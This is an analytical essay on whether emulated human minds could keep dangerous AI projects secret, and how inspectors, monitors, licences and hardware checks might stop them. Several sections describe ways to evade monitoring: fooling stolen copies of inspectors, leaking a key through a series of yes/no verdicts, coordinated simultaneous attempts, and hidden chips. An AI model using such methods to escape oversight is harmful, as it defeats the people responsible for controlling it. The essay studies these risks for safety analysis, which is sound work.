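Real whistle-blowers seem rarer than the 1% in this example. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, models a conspiracy of N people, each with a chance p of giving it away in a year. The chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. He estimates p from three real scandals. The lowest value, about 4 in a million, came from PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. The highest, about 245 in a million, came from the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For a five-year project with a thousand unrelated staff, the chance of exposure would be 2% at the lowest rate and 66% at the highest.

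On those figures, a builder might keep a project secret without any copies at all, and loyalty would add less than the 1% example suggests. But Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as people who knew about PRISM, although he thought the real number was probably much smaller. If only a thousand had known, the rate would be about thirty times higher. His formula is also flawed when the number of conspirators changes over time. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Grimes agreed with a reader that it understated the risk of exposure for shrinking groups. This flaw doesn't affect the example here because the staff is constant.

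Resets could silence potential whistle-blowers before they decided to speak out. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic tests in 1998, had already spent years writing hundreds of letters about them to his superiors. A copy that the clan reset every evening would lose that day's doubts, and its replacement would have to rediscover any flaw it had found in a safety test. Grimes found it unrealistic for a conspiracy to get rid of its members quickly, because the removals would create panic and make the remaining members more likely to talk. Copies that had agreed to deletion in advance would not have that reason to panic.

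Outsiders on the staff would make a warning more likely. If 100 of the thousand workers were unrelated experts who each had a 1% chance of reporting the project, and the other 900 all made the same decision, the project would stay secret only 36% of the time. A clan that needed the outsiders' expertise could avoid this risk by retraining its own members.

A clan could also ask outside experts to check the AI, but their approval might be hard to trust. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and thinks it could make emulations rely less on professional experts. A safety reviewer who was a copy of the builder would have a conflict of interest.

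Whether loyalty reduces the danger overall depends largely on who can afford to build unsafe AI. If single copies can, loyalty might stop many more projects than it conceals. If only clans can, as the cost of training suggests, loyalty would stop relatively few projects and help hide the rest.

### Rivalry between clans

Devotion to one clan gives a member no reason to protect the others. Shulman expects competition between superorganisms to create strong pressure towards risky experiments. Where income barely covers the cost of hardware, a clan that becomes slightly more productive can expand enormously, while one that falls behind may be unable to keep its members running. Clans might therefore alter their own minds to increase output, even if this made insanity or changed values more likely. Shulman was writing about experiments with emulation software, but a clan would face similar pressure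 to build a designed AI if it expected the AI to do the clan's work more cheaply.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a risk falls on one clan or on everyone. Suppose that each of 300 clans repeatedly tries an experiment with a 99% chance of raising its productivity by a fifth and a 1% chance of ruining the clan. After ten rounds, about 271 clans would remain, each about six times as productive as before, and a clan that had refused to take part could probably no longer afford its hardware. The gamble would look sensible to almost all the survivors. But if a failed experiment ruined every clan instead of just the one that tried it, the chance of disaster in the first round alone would be 95%.

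Loyal clans might also accept losses that would deter other groups. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. People who cared about their own survival would see that loss as a disaster. A superorganism could treat it like any other round of deletion, because it could make new copies on the hardware it captured.

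By the same reasoning, even the boldest clan has a motive to avoid extinction. A clan can accept the loss of 90% of its members only if the rest survive to replace them, and an AI that destroyed every computer and saved state would leave no survivors. The danger comes from clans that wrongly believe they could recover from a failure, or that expect a rival to build the AI if they don't.

Agreements between clans could reduce that pressure, but Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, which would make lasting promises difficult. Shulman was more hopeful because he thought rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, with each inspector loyal to the clan that sent it.

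## Whether emulations could watch one another closely enough

A treaty between rival clans would need inspectors who could search a competitor's computers without stealing its secrets. Human inspectors remember what they see, so anyone with secrets has a reason to refuse them access. An emulated inspector could examine the evidence, report any violation and then forget everything else.

### Inspectors from rival clans

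Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different superorganism. They agree to restrict a dangerous technology, and each supplies members for joint inspection teams that observe and test every citizen on both sides. A team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all its members see the same sensory feeds. Each member has a separate way to alert the outside world, so a corrupt colleague cannot suppress a report. Messages must be public and too short to hide a code. Operators regularly reset the inspectors, so a state can admit them without fear that they will help an enemy plan an attack. Shulman thought many superorganisms could join on these terms and eventually form a singleton.

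Resetting inspectors after each visit also erases their memory of what looked slightly odd, so a builder could hide a project by changing things gradually. Inspectors could leave notes for their successors in a sealed archive on the site, but the host would then have to trust the archive.

Separate alarms also create the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most suspicious inspector decides for the whole team. If a team had one member from each of 300 clans, and each member had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on any day, the team would raise one on about a quarter of days. A clan that was losing a commercial race might also raise a false alarm deliberately. A second team would have to check each alarm before anyone acted on it, which would take time.

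### Looking inside a suspect

Hanson thinks emulations could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. He expects teammates to do this among themselves while controlling their expressions to hide their thoughts from outsiders. The method would presumably work best between copies of the same person, because their brains match most closely. So the best reader of a suspect's mind would be another member of the suspect's clan of copies, who might sympathise with the suspect's project.

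Investigators could also start a copy of the suspect from a saved state and question it, or offer it a place in a forbidden project and see whether it accepts. Acceptance would show only what the suspect might do, which is weaker evidence than proof of what the suspect has done. Running someone's copy without consent also comes very close to the kidnapping that emulations would fear most.

Such tests work better on a short list of suspects than on a whole population. Suppose 1,000 of a billion residents are secretly building an AI, and a test identifies 99% of them but wrongly accuses 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 builders and about a million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the accused would be guilty. Testing more copies of the same people would help little if some trait made every copy of an innocent person fail.

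Hanson's "safe" is less intrusive. Two emulations each put a short-lived copy of themselves into a sealed computer, where one copy can show the other its secret evidence. Only one bit comes out, a yes or no, which lets one emulation show another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know." Hanson also expects short-lived police copies to study private information and report only the crimes they find. A copy of an AI inspector could read a clan's designs and training records in a safe and report only whether they show a treaty violation.

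*Auditor in a Box* proposes a present-day version, with a language model as the inspector. Two parties sign a plan for the audit and submit confidential information to a model that runs in a protected part of a processor. Neither can read the other's information or change the plan alone. Both must trust the hardware and trust the model to judge correctly in cases like those it was built for. Because the model is publicly available, each party can experiment on an identical copy as often as it likes.

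A clan that stole an inspector's saved state could show false records to one copy after another until it found a version that fooled them all. A freshly reset inspector would then probably fall for it too. Clans would need to guard the saved states closely and change inspectors often. They would also have to limit the number of visits, because a corrupt inspector could send a coded message through a series of verdicts. A single yes or no reveals very little, but 128 of them could transmit a 128-bit encryption key.

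### How many attempts inspectors could miss

Suppose that 1,000 groups try to build a dangerous AI and that inspectors catch each attempt with probability q. If catching one group has no effect on the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − q¹⁰⁰⁰. Keeping that chance at 1% requires a q of about 0.99999, or one miss in 100,000. Inspectors who caught 99% of attempts would miss about ten.

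Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain why a formula of this kind can mislead. They consider a company that runs a large number of AI systems, any of which might try to cause a catastrophe. If the company catches a serious attempt, it might withdraw all its systems until it has shown again that they are safe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If attempts are independent and come one at a time, the chance of this is

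P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If inspectors catch 99% of attempts and the other 1% succeed, the risk is 1%, no matter how many other groups are waiting to try. The table applies both formulas to the 1,000 groups. Its last column assumes that groups act ten at a time, so the reaction to one attempt comes too late to stop the other nine.

| Chance of catching each attempt (q) | Risk if nobody reacts | Risk if the first catch stops all later attempts | Risk if ten attempts happen at once |
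|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | practically 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 0.99 | 99.996% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 0.999 | 63% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.99999 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

A good reaction therefore reduces the risk as much as cutting the inspectors' miss rate a thousandfold. But this benefit is smaller when some attempts fail unnoticed. If 1% of attempts succeed, inspectors catch 20% and the other 79% fail unnoticed, the risk is about 4.8%. Clymer and colleagues add that a group whose attempt fails unnoticed can learn about the controls and do better next time.

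### What the reaction requires

A company can withdraw its own systems, but a society of clans would need authority over every large training run, including those of clans that had done nothing wrong. Some means of exercising that authority have at least been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if all AI chips are in monitored buildings, each building's operator can cut power to its chips from one place. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence.

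The stop also has to come quickly. If the 1,000 attempts were spread evenly over ten years, about eight would begin each month. A stop that took a month to organise would allow about eight more, which at q = 0.99 would raise the risk from 1% to about 9%. For emulations running at a thousand times human speed, that month of negotiation would be more than 80 years of subjective time.

Catching builders would also need to have a lasting effect. If work resumed after each catch and nobody had fixed the weakness that let builders get so far, every restart would bring another 1% risk. After a hundred restarts, the cumulative risk would be 63%.

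Clymer and colleagues warn that AI systems might defeat a response by all acting at once, and suggest watching for the messages they would need to agree on a time. Copies of one person might not need messages, because they could have chosen a date before they separated. If a thousand copies used a thousand different plans, inspectors with a q of 0.99 would almost certainly miss some. If they all used the same plan, the inspectors would probably catch either all of them or none, and the risk of missing any would be closer to 1%. Similarity therefore makes copies more likely to act together, but it also makes it less likely that any of them will find a plan that gets past the inspectors.

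### What monitors would cost

Shulman suggests that a government could run one monitor for each resident. Hanson estimates that an emulation's cost is proportional to its speed. If that is right, a monitor who keeps pace with a resident needs as much computing power as the resident does. One monitor per resident would take half of the computing power that runs minds, and one per hundred residents would take about 1%. If three rival clans each insisted on supplying a monitor in every case, the shares would rise to 75% and about 3%.

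Based on the earlier figures for a brain's computing power, monitoring a billion residents one to one would use as much computation each year as 63,000 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Bostrom has proposed a cheaper system for humans, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that transmits sound and video. He estimates that tags costing $140 each would take less than 1% of world output, according to a press report reposted as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*. The newspaper Cherwell describes a version in which AI would monitor the recordings. AI could also lower the cost of monitoring emulations by passing only suspicious moments to an emulated inspector, but a mistake by the AI might then affect every inspection at once.

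One monitor per hundred residents might be enough to catch large projects. Each resident would be watched 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes in a subjective day. If monitors pick hours at random, residents cannot tell when they are being watched, and any watched hour of work on the project reveals it, then the chance of escaping notice for h hours of work is 0.99ʰ. That chance falls to 1% after about 460 hours. A lone builder working 12 hours a day would reach that point in 38 days, but a team of a thousand would reach it in less than half an hour. Even if a monitor recognised the project in only one watched hour in a thousand, the team would have a 99% chance of being discovered within 38 working days.

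Random checks work best against long projects with many workers, the kind a clan would run. They can't detect copies that are missing from the register of residents, and a secret project could be staffed entirely with such copies. Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies could watch rival countries' AI researchers for signs that someone had joined a secret project. But an emulated researcher could go on working in public while an unregistered copy did the secret work.

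### Policing computers to prevent mind-theft

Emulations would have reasons unrelated to AI to police computers. Hanson expects most of them to fear mind-theft, because a thief could torture a stolen copy, enslave it or learn its secrets. He also expects mind-theft to cause great moral outrage. Any private computer large enough to run a person could be used as a prison, so emulations might demand inspections.

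Inspectors looking for stolen minds held captive would have to find very small machines. On Hanson's 1994 estimate, running one mind at human speed takes about as much computing power as two or three modern AI chips provide. Inspectors who could reliably find one such mind should therefore have little trouble finding an AI training run on 100,000 chips, if they also searched the chips used for training. They might overlook those chips if hardware for emulations is as specialised as Hanson expects.

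However, emulations that fear theft would also want to stop others from looking into their computers. The strong encryption and sealed hardware that protected their minds could also hide a secret AI project. Safes would reduce this conflict by letting a police copy look without taking anything away. Hanson thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, so the demand for inspections may also be weaker than the horror of mind-theft suggests. If the argument is right, emulations would have a head start in building a system of inspection, but it is unclear how much they would let inspectors see.

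### What inspectors can check today

Researchers are already working out how governments could verify an agreement on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into preventing known chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go into monitored buildings, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are feasible, with shutdown as a last resort, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment to produce them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

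Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. A thousand chips are much harder to spot. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with no obvious external cooling, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity. If the owner deliberately hides a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

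As calculated earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could match Grok 4's training in four years. A container of 100 chips would take 400 years, but only four if better methods cut the required computation to a hundredth. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to become harder as AI research advances.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about small projects, because the same advances also help people with more chips. Those people would probably keep the most capable AI and could use it to defend against weaker systems. This is reassuring if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but less so if any AI above a fixed level of ability could do irreversible harm.

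On Hanson's estimate, a world with a billion emulations would need the equivalent of 2.5 billion of today's chips, more than a hundred times the present stock. If inspectors lost track of one chip in twenty, as they might today, 125 million would be missing. Hanson also thinks factories could copy themselves in a few weeks, so the amount of hardware would grow quickly. If the stock of computers doubled every three weeks, a register three weeks out of date would miss half of them.

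Fast growth would also help, because old chips would soon be a small part of the total. If every new chip contained a monitoring device, 99.9% of computers would have one after ten doublings, or 30 weeks. But someone would have to design the device first. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. For example, a meter built into each chip to count its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and, at today's pace, another four years to spread widely.

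Some checks on known data centres are closer to use. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check the work an owner declares. The inspector records a hash, a short code calculated from the data, for everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The owner must later show that the declared work would have produced the same traffic. The method does not cover undeclared hardware.

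Aarne and Petrie also describe a hardware counterpart to Shulman's joint teams. Two rival blocs each make a security processor for the same AI device, which locks if the two processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc has to trust the other's processor, but both must trust the enclosure around the processors. Each bloc could keep a representative in the factory during production, and inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices. If a thousand devices had been sabotaged, inspectors who examined one in every thousand devices would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the sabotaged ones.

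### Six layers, and what copying does to them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence and lists six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently caught 90% of violations. Together they would miss one violation in a million, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be 0.1%, even if nobody reacted to the first one caught.

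Emulation would weaken some of these layers. Baker and colleagues say that whistle-blower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and a project run by copies can have very loyal accomplices. Interviews depend on whether people can lie convincingly, and a clan could also select staff who lie well. If both layers failed, the other four would miss one attempt in 10,000, and the risk would rise to 9.5%. If the project also used hidden chips without taps or sensors, the two remaining layers would miss one attempt in a hundred. At that rate, only a quick reaction could keep the risk near 1%.

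Loyal copies would also undermine some of the methods that governments could use first. Baker and colleagues think that the three layers involving people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that it will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until research has made substantial progress. Emulation would improve interviews in one way, though, because investigators with permission could question many fresh copies of the same witness and compare their answers.

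### Monitors who are corrupt or too slow

A police force of copies of one inspector could become corrupt all at once. If the chance of that were 1%, hiring more copies would barely reduce it. With inspectors from three clans, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be one in a million. Shulman's joint teams therefore get most of their value from including different clans, and would lose it if the clans colluded.

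Outsiders also need a way to check the inspectors. *AUDIT* (2018) describes a cryptographic system for holding courts, police and companies to account for secret electronic surveillance in the United States. It lets the public check that officials are not abusing their powers, without alerting the people under investigation. A similar system could publish proof that inspectors inside a safe had followed the rules, but it could not show that their judgement was right.

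Differences in speed would also make monitoring harder. A team running at a thousand times human speed would have 83 subjective years to finish its work and hide the evidence between monthly inspections by people running at normal speed. Inspectors could run equally fast, at a cost proportional to their speed, but not all work would require this. Fast thinking does not shorten a large training run, so slow inspectors would still have months to notice one. They would be much more likely to miss the design work that comes before it.

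Even a very reliable monitoring system might not last long in calendar time. In a post for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a small risk of conflict with humans in each generation of emulations would become a large risk over one human generation. At a thousand times human speed, 30 calendar years contain about a thousand emulated generations. A 0.1% risk in each would give about a 63% chance of at least one conflict in that time. The same calculation applies to a monitoring system if its failures come from the decisions and quarrels of fast emulations.

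### States outside the agreement

A state that refused to sign the agreement could give people a place to build unsafe AI. Koopmanschap and Barten propose keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of such countries, and they think nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie add that a state leaving the agreement would need time to restart its own production of unmonitored chips, which would give others time to respond. Both arguments depend on chip-making staying difficult and slow, but it may become easy and fast in an economy where the number of factories doubles every few weeks.

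Secret government sites in countries that have joined the agreement are a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie accept that it would be very hard to prove none exist, because governments can press companies to falsify their records. They expect the hidden computing power to be small compared with what inspectors can see. A small amount might not upset the balance of power between states, but a single hidden project could still be dangerous if the AI it built escaped control.

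### Whether the protection is worth its price

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument for accepting very strong surveillance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines it as the claim that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this Bostrom means a world with little ability to prevent crimes, no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people with many different motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

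A population with many capable actors and no inspectors would fit this description well. Shulman's teams could supply both missing abilities by searching for builders within each territory and enforcing agreements between territories. Bostrom told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He was describing what general protection against such technologies would require, which leaves open whether that protection would be worth having.

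Maxwell Tabarrok objects in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that different dangers have different remedies, and that one technology can make another safer, so the order in which they arrive matters. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance, and Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was careless. Bostrom offers only one consideration in favour of surveillance, which others might outweigh. For designed AI, Tabarrok's approach would mean looking for a defence that works even after someone has built a dangerous system. If such a defence arrived first, inspectors could tolerate missing some projects, whereas a single miss could otherwise be fatal.

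Caplan thinks a world government meant to prevent catastrophes could be worse than the catastrophes themselves. In Econlib (2008) he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could help cause one. In Econlib (2005) he had observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death.

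Emulation could make dictatorships last longer. A dictator could keep saved copies of themselves and never need a successor, and could reset the police before they began to sympathise with their victims. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because rulers could run faster than everyone else and fill trusted posts with copies of themselves. *3. Uploading* argues that thought police and torture would be far more effective in a virtual world, but it also recommends close supervision of emulations because they would not share one another's interests.

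80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that a lasting totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No past regime has come close. A clan that controlled a worldwide monitoring system would have much of what such a regime needs. Joint teams would make it harder for any one clan to take control, but would offer little protection if the clans agreed to rule together.

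Whether monitoring is worth having depends on values as well as probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 1% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 5% to 10%. It would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than 1.8 times as bad as the catastrophe, so people who thought tyranny twice as bad would refuse it.

Monitoring could be much less dangerous if it covered less. Baker and colleagues would inspect only computing that uses thousands of AI chips, protect confidential information, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Inspectors would look at data centres and leave most private computers and minds alone. This could work as long as a dangerous AI needed that much hardware. If a container of chips became enough for one, inspectors would have to search almost every private computer, and might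 then want to search minds as well.

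## Limiting who is copied and who may run emulations

Inspectors would have less to do if fewer people could misuse emulations. Governments could try to limit misuse by choosing whose brains scientists emulate, or by restricting who may own and run the emulations. Both limits would be easiest to apply at the start, when emulations are rare and scanning is expensive.

### The first people to be emulated

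Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that the first emulations will probably be more ethical than the average person. More people would want to emulate someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, and a new technology with such high stakes would attract a lot of public debate. Eth acknowledges that some bad people could still be emulated by paying for their own scans.

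In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a selection process modelled partly on NASA's choice of its first astronauts. Volunteers aged 21 to 65 could apply from anywhere in the world. Those who passed a basic check would take personality tests, which the organisers would make "a bit long and tedious" to put off anyone who was not serious. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. Feygin and colleagues would look for people who care about others' welfare and have little desire for power. They would exclude people convicted of violent crimes and people with certain psychiatric diagnoses. They would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

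If possible, a project would emulate a team of AI safety researchers together, in case one emulation behaved badly. The team would be well placed to work on safe AI, but its members would also be among the people best able to build dangerous AI. Emulating only poets would at first add almost no one with that ability, but would not help much with AI safety either.

Screening works much better for a handful of people than for a few hundred. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in a hundred qualified volunteers is reckless enough to build a dangerous AI, and that screening catches nine in ten of the reckless ones. If scientists emulate ten people, screening cuts the chance that at least one is reckless from about 10% to 1%. If they emulate 300, it cuts the chance from about 95% to 26%.

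Honest mistakes need a different kind of screening. In the earlier model, 300 clans of identical copies had a 99.9% chance of starting a project worth −2. That chance would fall to 33% if every original were more cautious by one standard deviation, and to about 1% if their errors were half as large. Good judgement therefore protects better than caution here, but it is hard to test how well someone would judge an AI that nobody has built yet.

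Volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks, even before any screening begins. Feygin and colleagues assume that the original person will survive, but current scanning methods destroy the brain. A healthy person who volunteered for an early attempt would be risking death for an uncertain result, and someone willing to do that might later take risks with AI. Scientists could instead scan the preserved brains of people who had already died.

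### Whether a good person makes a good emulation

Choosing the right person to copy helps only if the emulation turns out like that person. Eth thinks small mistakes in the emulation may be tolerable because brains can cope with small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists could also check an emulation for antisocial tendencies, whereas a designed AI might have a mind unlike any they had studied.

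The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is less optimistic because it distinguishes the brain's fast signalling from the slower changes involved in learning. Fast signalling seems robust, since patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. The slower changes are more delicate. Sedatives called benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a single small genetic difference measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first, then change in mood and personality as if it had been taking a drug for months.

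A brief psychiatric examination could miss this. Frequent resets would limit the change, but they would also erase what the emulation had learned.

### What experimenters and markets would select

After the first scans, people might experiment with changing emulated brains. Most changes would do damage, so anyone who experimented on their own copies would have to accept creating many broken minds. If a few changes worked, the people least troubled by the failures would end up with the most capable emulations. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports a similar worry from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, who wondered whether an emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity.

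Eth accepts that early selection for good character might not last in the mature economy that Hanson describes. By then employers would copy whoever made them the most profit, and Eth expects the profit motive to have a much stronger effect than anyone's wish to emulate good people.

Profitable workers might still be safer than average. Eth borrows Hanson's prediction that most emulations would be smarter, more patient and less error-prone than most people today, which should help them avoid mistakes in designing AI. There is weaker evidence that they would also be more law-abiding, more trustworthy, better coordinated and more concerned with preparing for disasters, which should help them enforce a ban. But an emulation economy would also be much more competitive than today's, and Eth warns that firms racing to build AI might treat safeguards as luxuries.

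These predictions describe typical emulations, but the danger comes from the exceptions. A population that is very law-abiding on average can still contain a clan that breaks the law or finds a country where building unsafe AI is legal.

Shulman recommends shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, hoping they would later form a singleton with values close to ours. The choice of the first few people would then have a lasting effect because they, or their copies, would control what came later. Without that control, their good character would matter less with each new clan.

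### How many actors a licence would leave

A monopoly or strict licensing would let a few organisations control who is copied and which experiments go ahead, and would greatly reduce the number of capable actors. The table uses the earlier formula for independent actors, counting each licence holder or clan as one actor.

| True value of the project | One licence holder | Ten licence holders | Open market with 300 clans |
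|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 82% | practically 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 21% | 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 33% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.95% |

The risk in an open market could be much higher than the last column shows. If each of a billion copies in those 300 clans could act alone, and the correlation within a clan were 0.9, the risk at −4 would be 84%, as calculated earlier. An open market would also let rich humans hire compliant experts for their own projects.

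A single licence holder counts as one actor only if its emulations cannot act without permission. If it ran a thousand copies of one person, with the same correlation, and any copy could start a project alone, the risk at −4 would be about 0.09%, which is still small but about thirty times the figure in the table.

The licence could require emulations of different people to agree before a project starts. Suppose the holder has emulated ten people who judge independently. A project worth −2 has a 21% chance of going ahead if any one of them can start it, 2% if two must agree, and 0.1% if three must agree. At least three of the ten would almost always favour a project worth +2, so the rule would rarely block good projects. Eth wants to emulate people from different cultures, as do Feygin and colleagues. Their differences would help them catch one another's mistakes under a rule like this, but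 would make it more likely that one of them went ahead if each could act alone.

### What a four-year lead would buy

A monopoly would also give its owner time. Salamon points out that an arms race encourages builders to neglect safety for speed. Her example is a four-year lead, as long as the one the United States had in building a nuclear bomb. For emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, that lead would last 4,000 subjective years.

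Salamon adds the condition that a lot of hardware must be available. By Hanson's estimates, a hundred researchers at that speed would need about 250,000 of today's AI chips, far fewer than the largest AI companies already use.

The 2026 memo's estimate is much less favourable. Using a detailed model of neurons from the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, it concludes that one emulation would need 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Most would be needed for their memory, because the state of a brain's synapses takes up 3–5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Speed would be limited to about five times human speed, because all the chips must finish calculating and exchange results for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time before any can start the next. At a hundred times human speed, they would have one microsecond per step, about as long as a message takes to cross the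 network and back.

A four-year lead would then give 20 years of thought instead of 4,000. Copies could work in parallel, but by the memo's estimate, 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 would run only about 20 emulations, and all of it about 2,000. At five times human speed, 20 emulations would do 400 years of work in four years. At the memo's rate of $40,000 an hour per emulation, this would cost about $28 billion. A hundred human researchers could also do 400 years of work in four years, for a small fraction of the price.

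These figures are for early emulations on current chips. At 20,000 chips each, a billion emulations would need 20 trillion chips, so billions of emulations would be practical only if each needed far less computing power. Simpler models of neurons might reduce it that much.

Expensive emulations would be easier to license. Ten thousand chips use enough power for satellites to find the building that houses them. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, argues that a malicious person's electricity use and hardware purchases would make them "light up like a beacon on the map". This is plausible if each emulation needs its own data centre, but not if it needs only two or three chips, as Hanson's estimate implies.

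Cheap, fast hardware would give the leading project thousands of subjective years to think, but it would also make emulations easier for others to run, so a monopoly would be harder to enforce. *Superintelligence 27* includes Bostrom's related point that abundant hardware gives small AI projects a better chance, and that small projects are less likely to be careful about safety.

### How a monopoly could fail

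One stolen emulation file could end a monopoly, because a thief with the hardware to run it could copy it to make an entire staff of trained researchers. Shulman expected the incentives for piracy to be "unprecedentedly great", since emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today.

The memo estimates that a description of one brain's wiring would take about two petabytes. Sending it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than 18 days, so security staff would have a good chance of noticing. But the data would fit on a hundred 20-terabyte hard drives, which an insider might smuggle out. The risk would rise with the number of sites that held a copy. If each site had a 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, a theft that year would be unlikely with one site and almost certain with a thousand. Nobody could reliably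 undo a theft, because the thief could make backups.

Choosing carefully who is copied would offer little protection if an emulation were stolen. The thief could lie to a fresh copy about who it worked for and what the project was, and reset it whenever it became suspicious. A stolen emulation of an AI safety researcher would be especially useful to someone who wanted to build an AI.

Rivals could also scan brains of their own. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, $1–2 billion in microscope parts, and 1,000–2,000 laboratory workers. A small group could not afford this, but many governments and large companies could, and one country's licence would not bind them. However, *Superintelligence 27* suggests that emulations would extend the lead of whoever developed them first, and Shulman thought that a large enough lead might allow one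 power to disarm the others.

A monopoly that secure would be dangerous in itself. At the workshop Wiley describes, the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the possibility that a single malicious person could become all-powerful after being emulated. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a few wise people or the general public should control AI. He observed that a few people already control it, but they are the corporate and military leaders who happened to take charge, and nobody selected them for wisdom. Goertzel preferred democratic control. Wiley doubted that this would be safe for minorities, since a majority can be oppressive too.

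In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively recommend developing emulation openly, with free software that anyone can use. They think openness appears safer if people can protect their computers, but may be more dangerous if attackers can easily steal processing power. They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

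Secure computers would make open emulation less dangerous in one way, because fewer people could steal minds or hardware. But they would also protect a reckless builder from interference. Open emulation might prevent one group from dominating everybody else, while increasing the number of groups that could build a dangerous AI.

### Whether emulation should come first

Salamon leaned towards emulation first, partly because people could prepare for minds they already understood. Eth agrees. Almost everyone expects designed AI to become more powerful than emulations eventually, so somebody will have to build it safely. Eth thinks a team of highly competent emulations might fail at this but would be more likely to succeed than ordinary humans. Emulations running at high speed could also quickly provide the human feedback that AI systems need to learn our values.

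Bostrom's doubt is about the second transition, because developing emulation first would mean facing two risks instead of one. 80,000 Hours also warns in its profile of emulation that the total risk could be higher, and it is unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good.

Suppose designed AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it came first, and the arrival of emulations would carry a 5% risk. Developing emulations first would then be safer only if it cut the later risk from designed AI to less than about 16%.

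*Superintelligence 27* gives reasons why developing emulations first might make AI safer. The later transition to AI should be less explosive if fast, numerous emulations already exist, and an AI should be easier to control if its controllers are closer to it in ability. It adds that promoting emulation looks better to people who doubt that humans can solve the control problem, but worse to people who fear a world of many competing powers.

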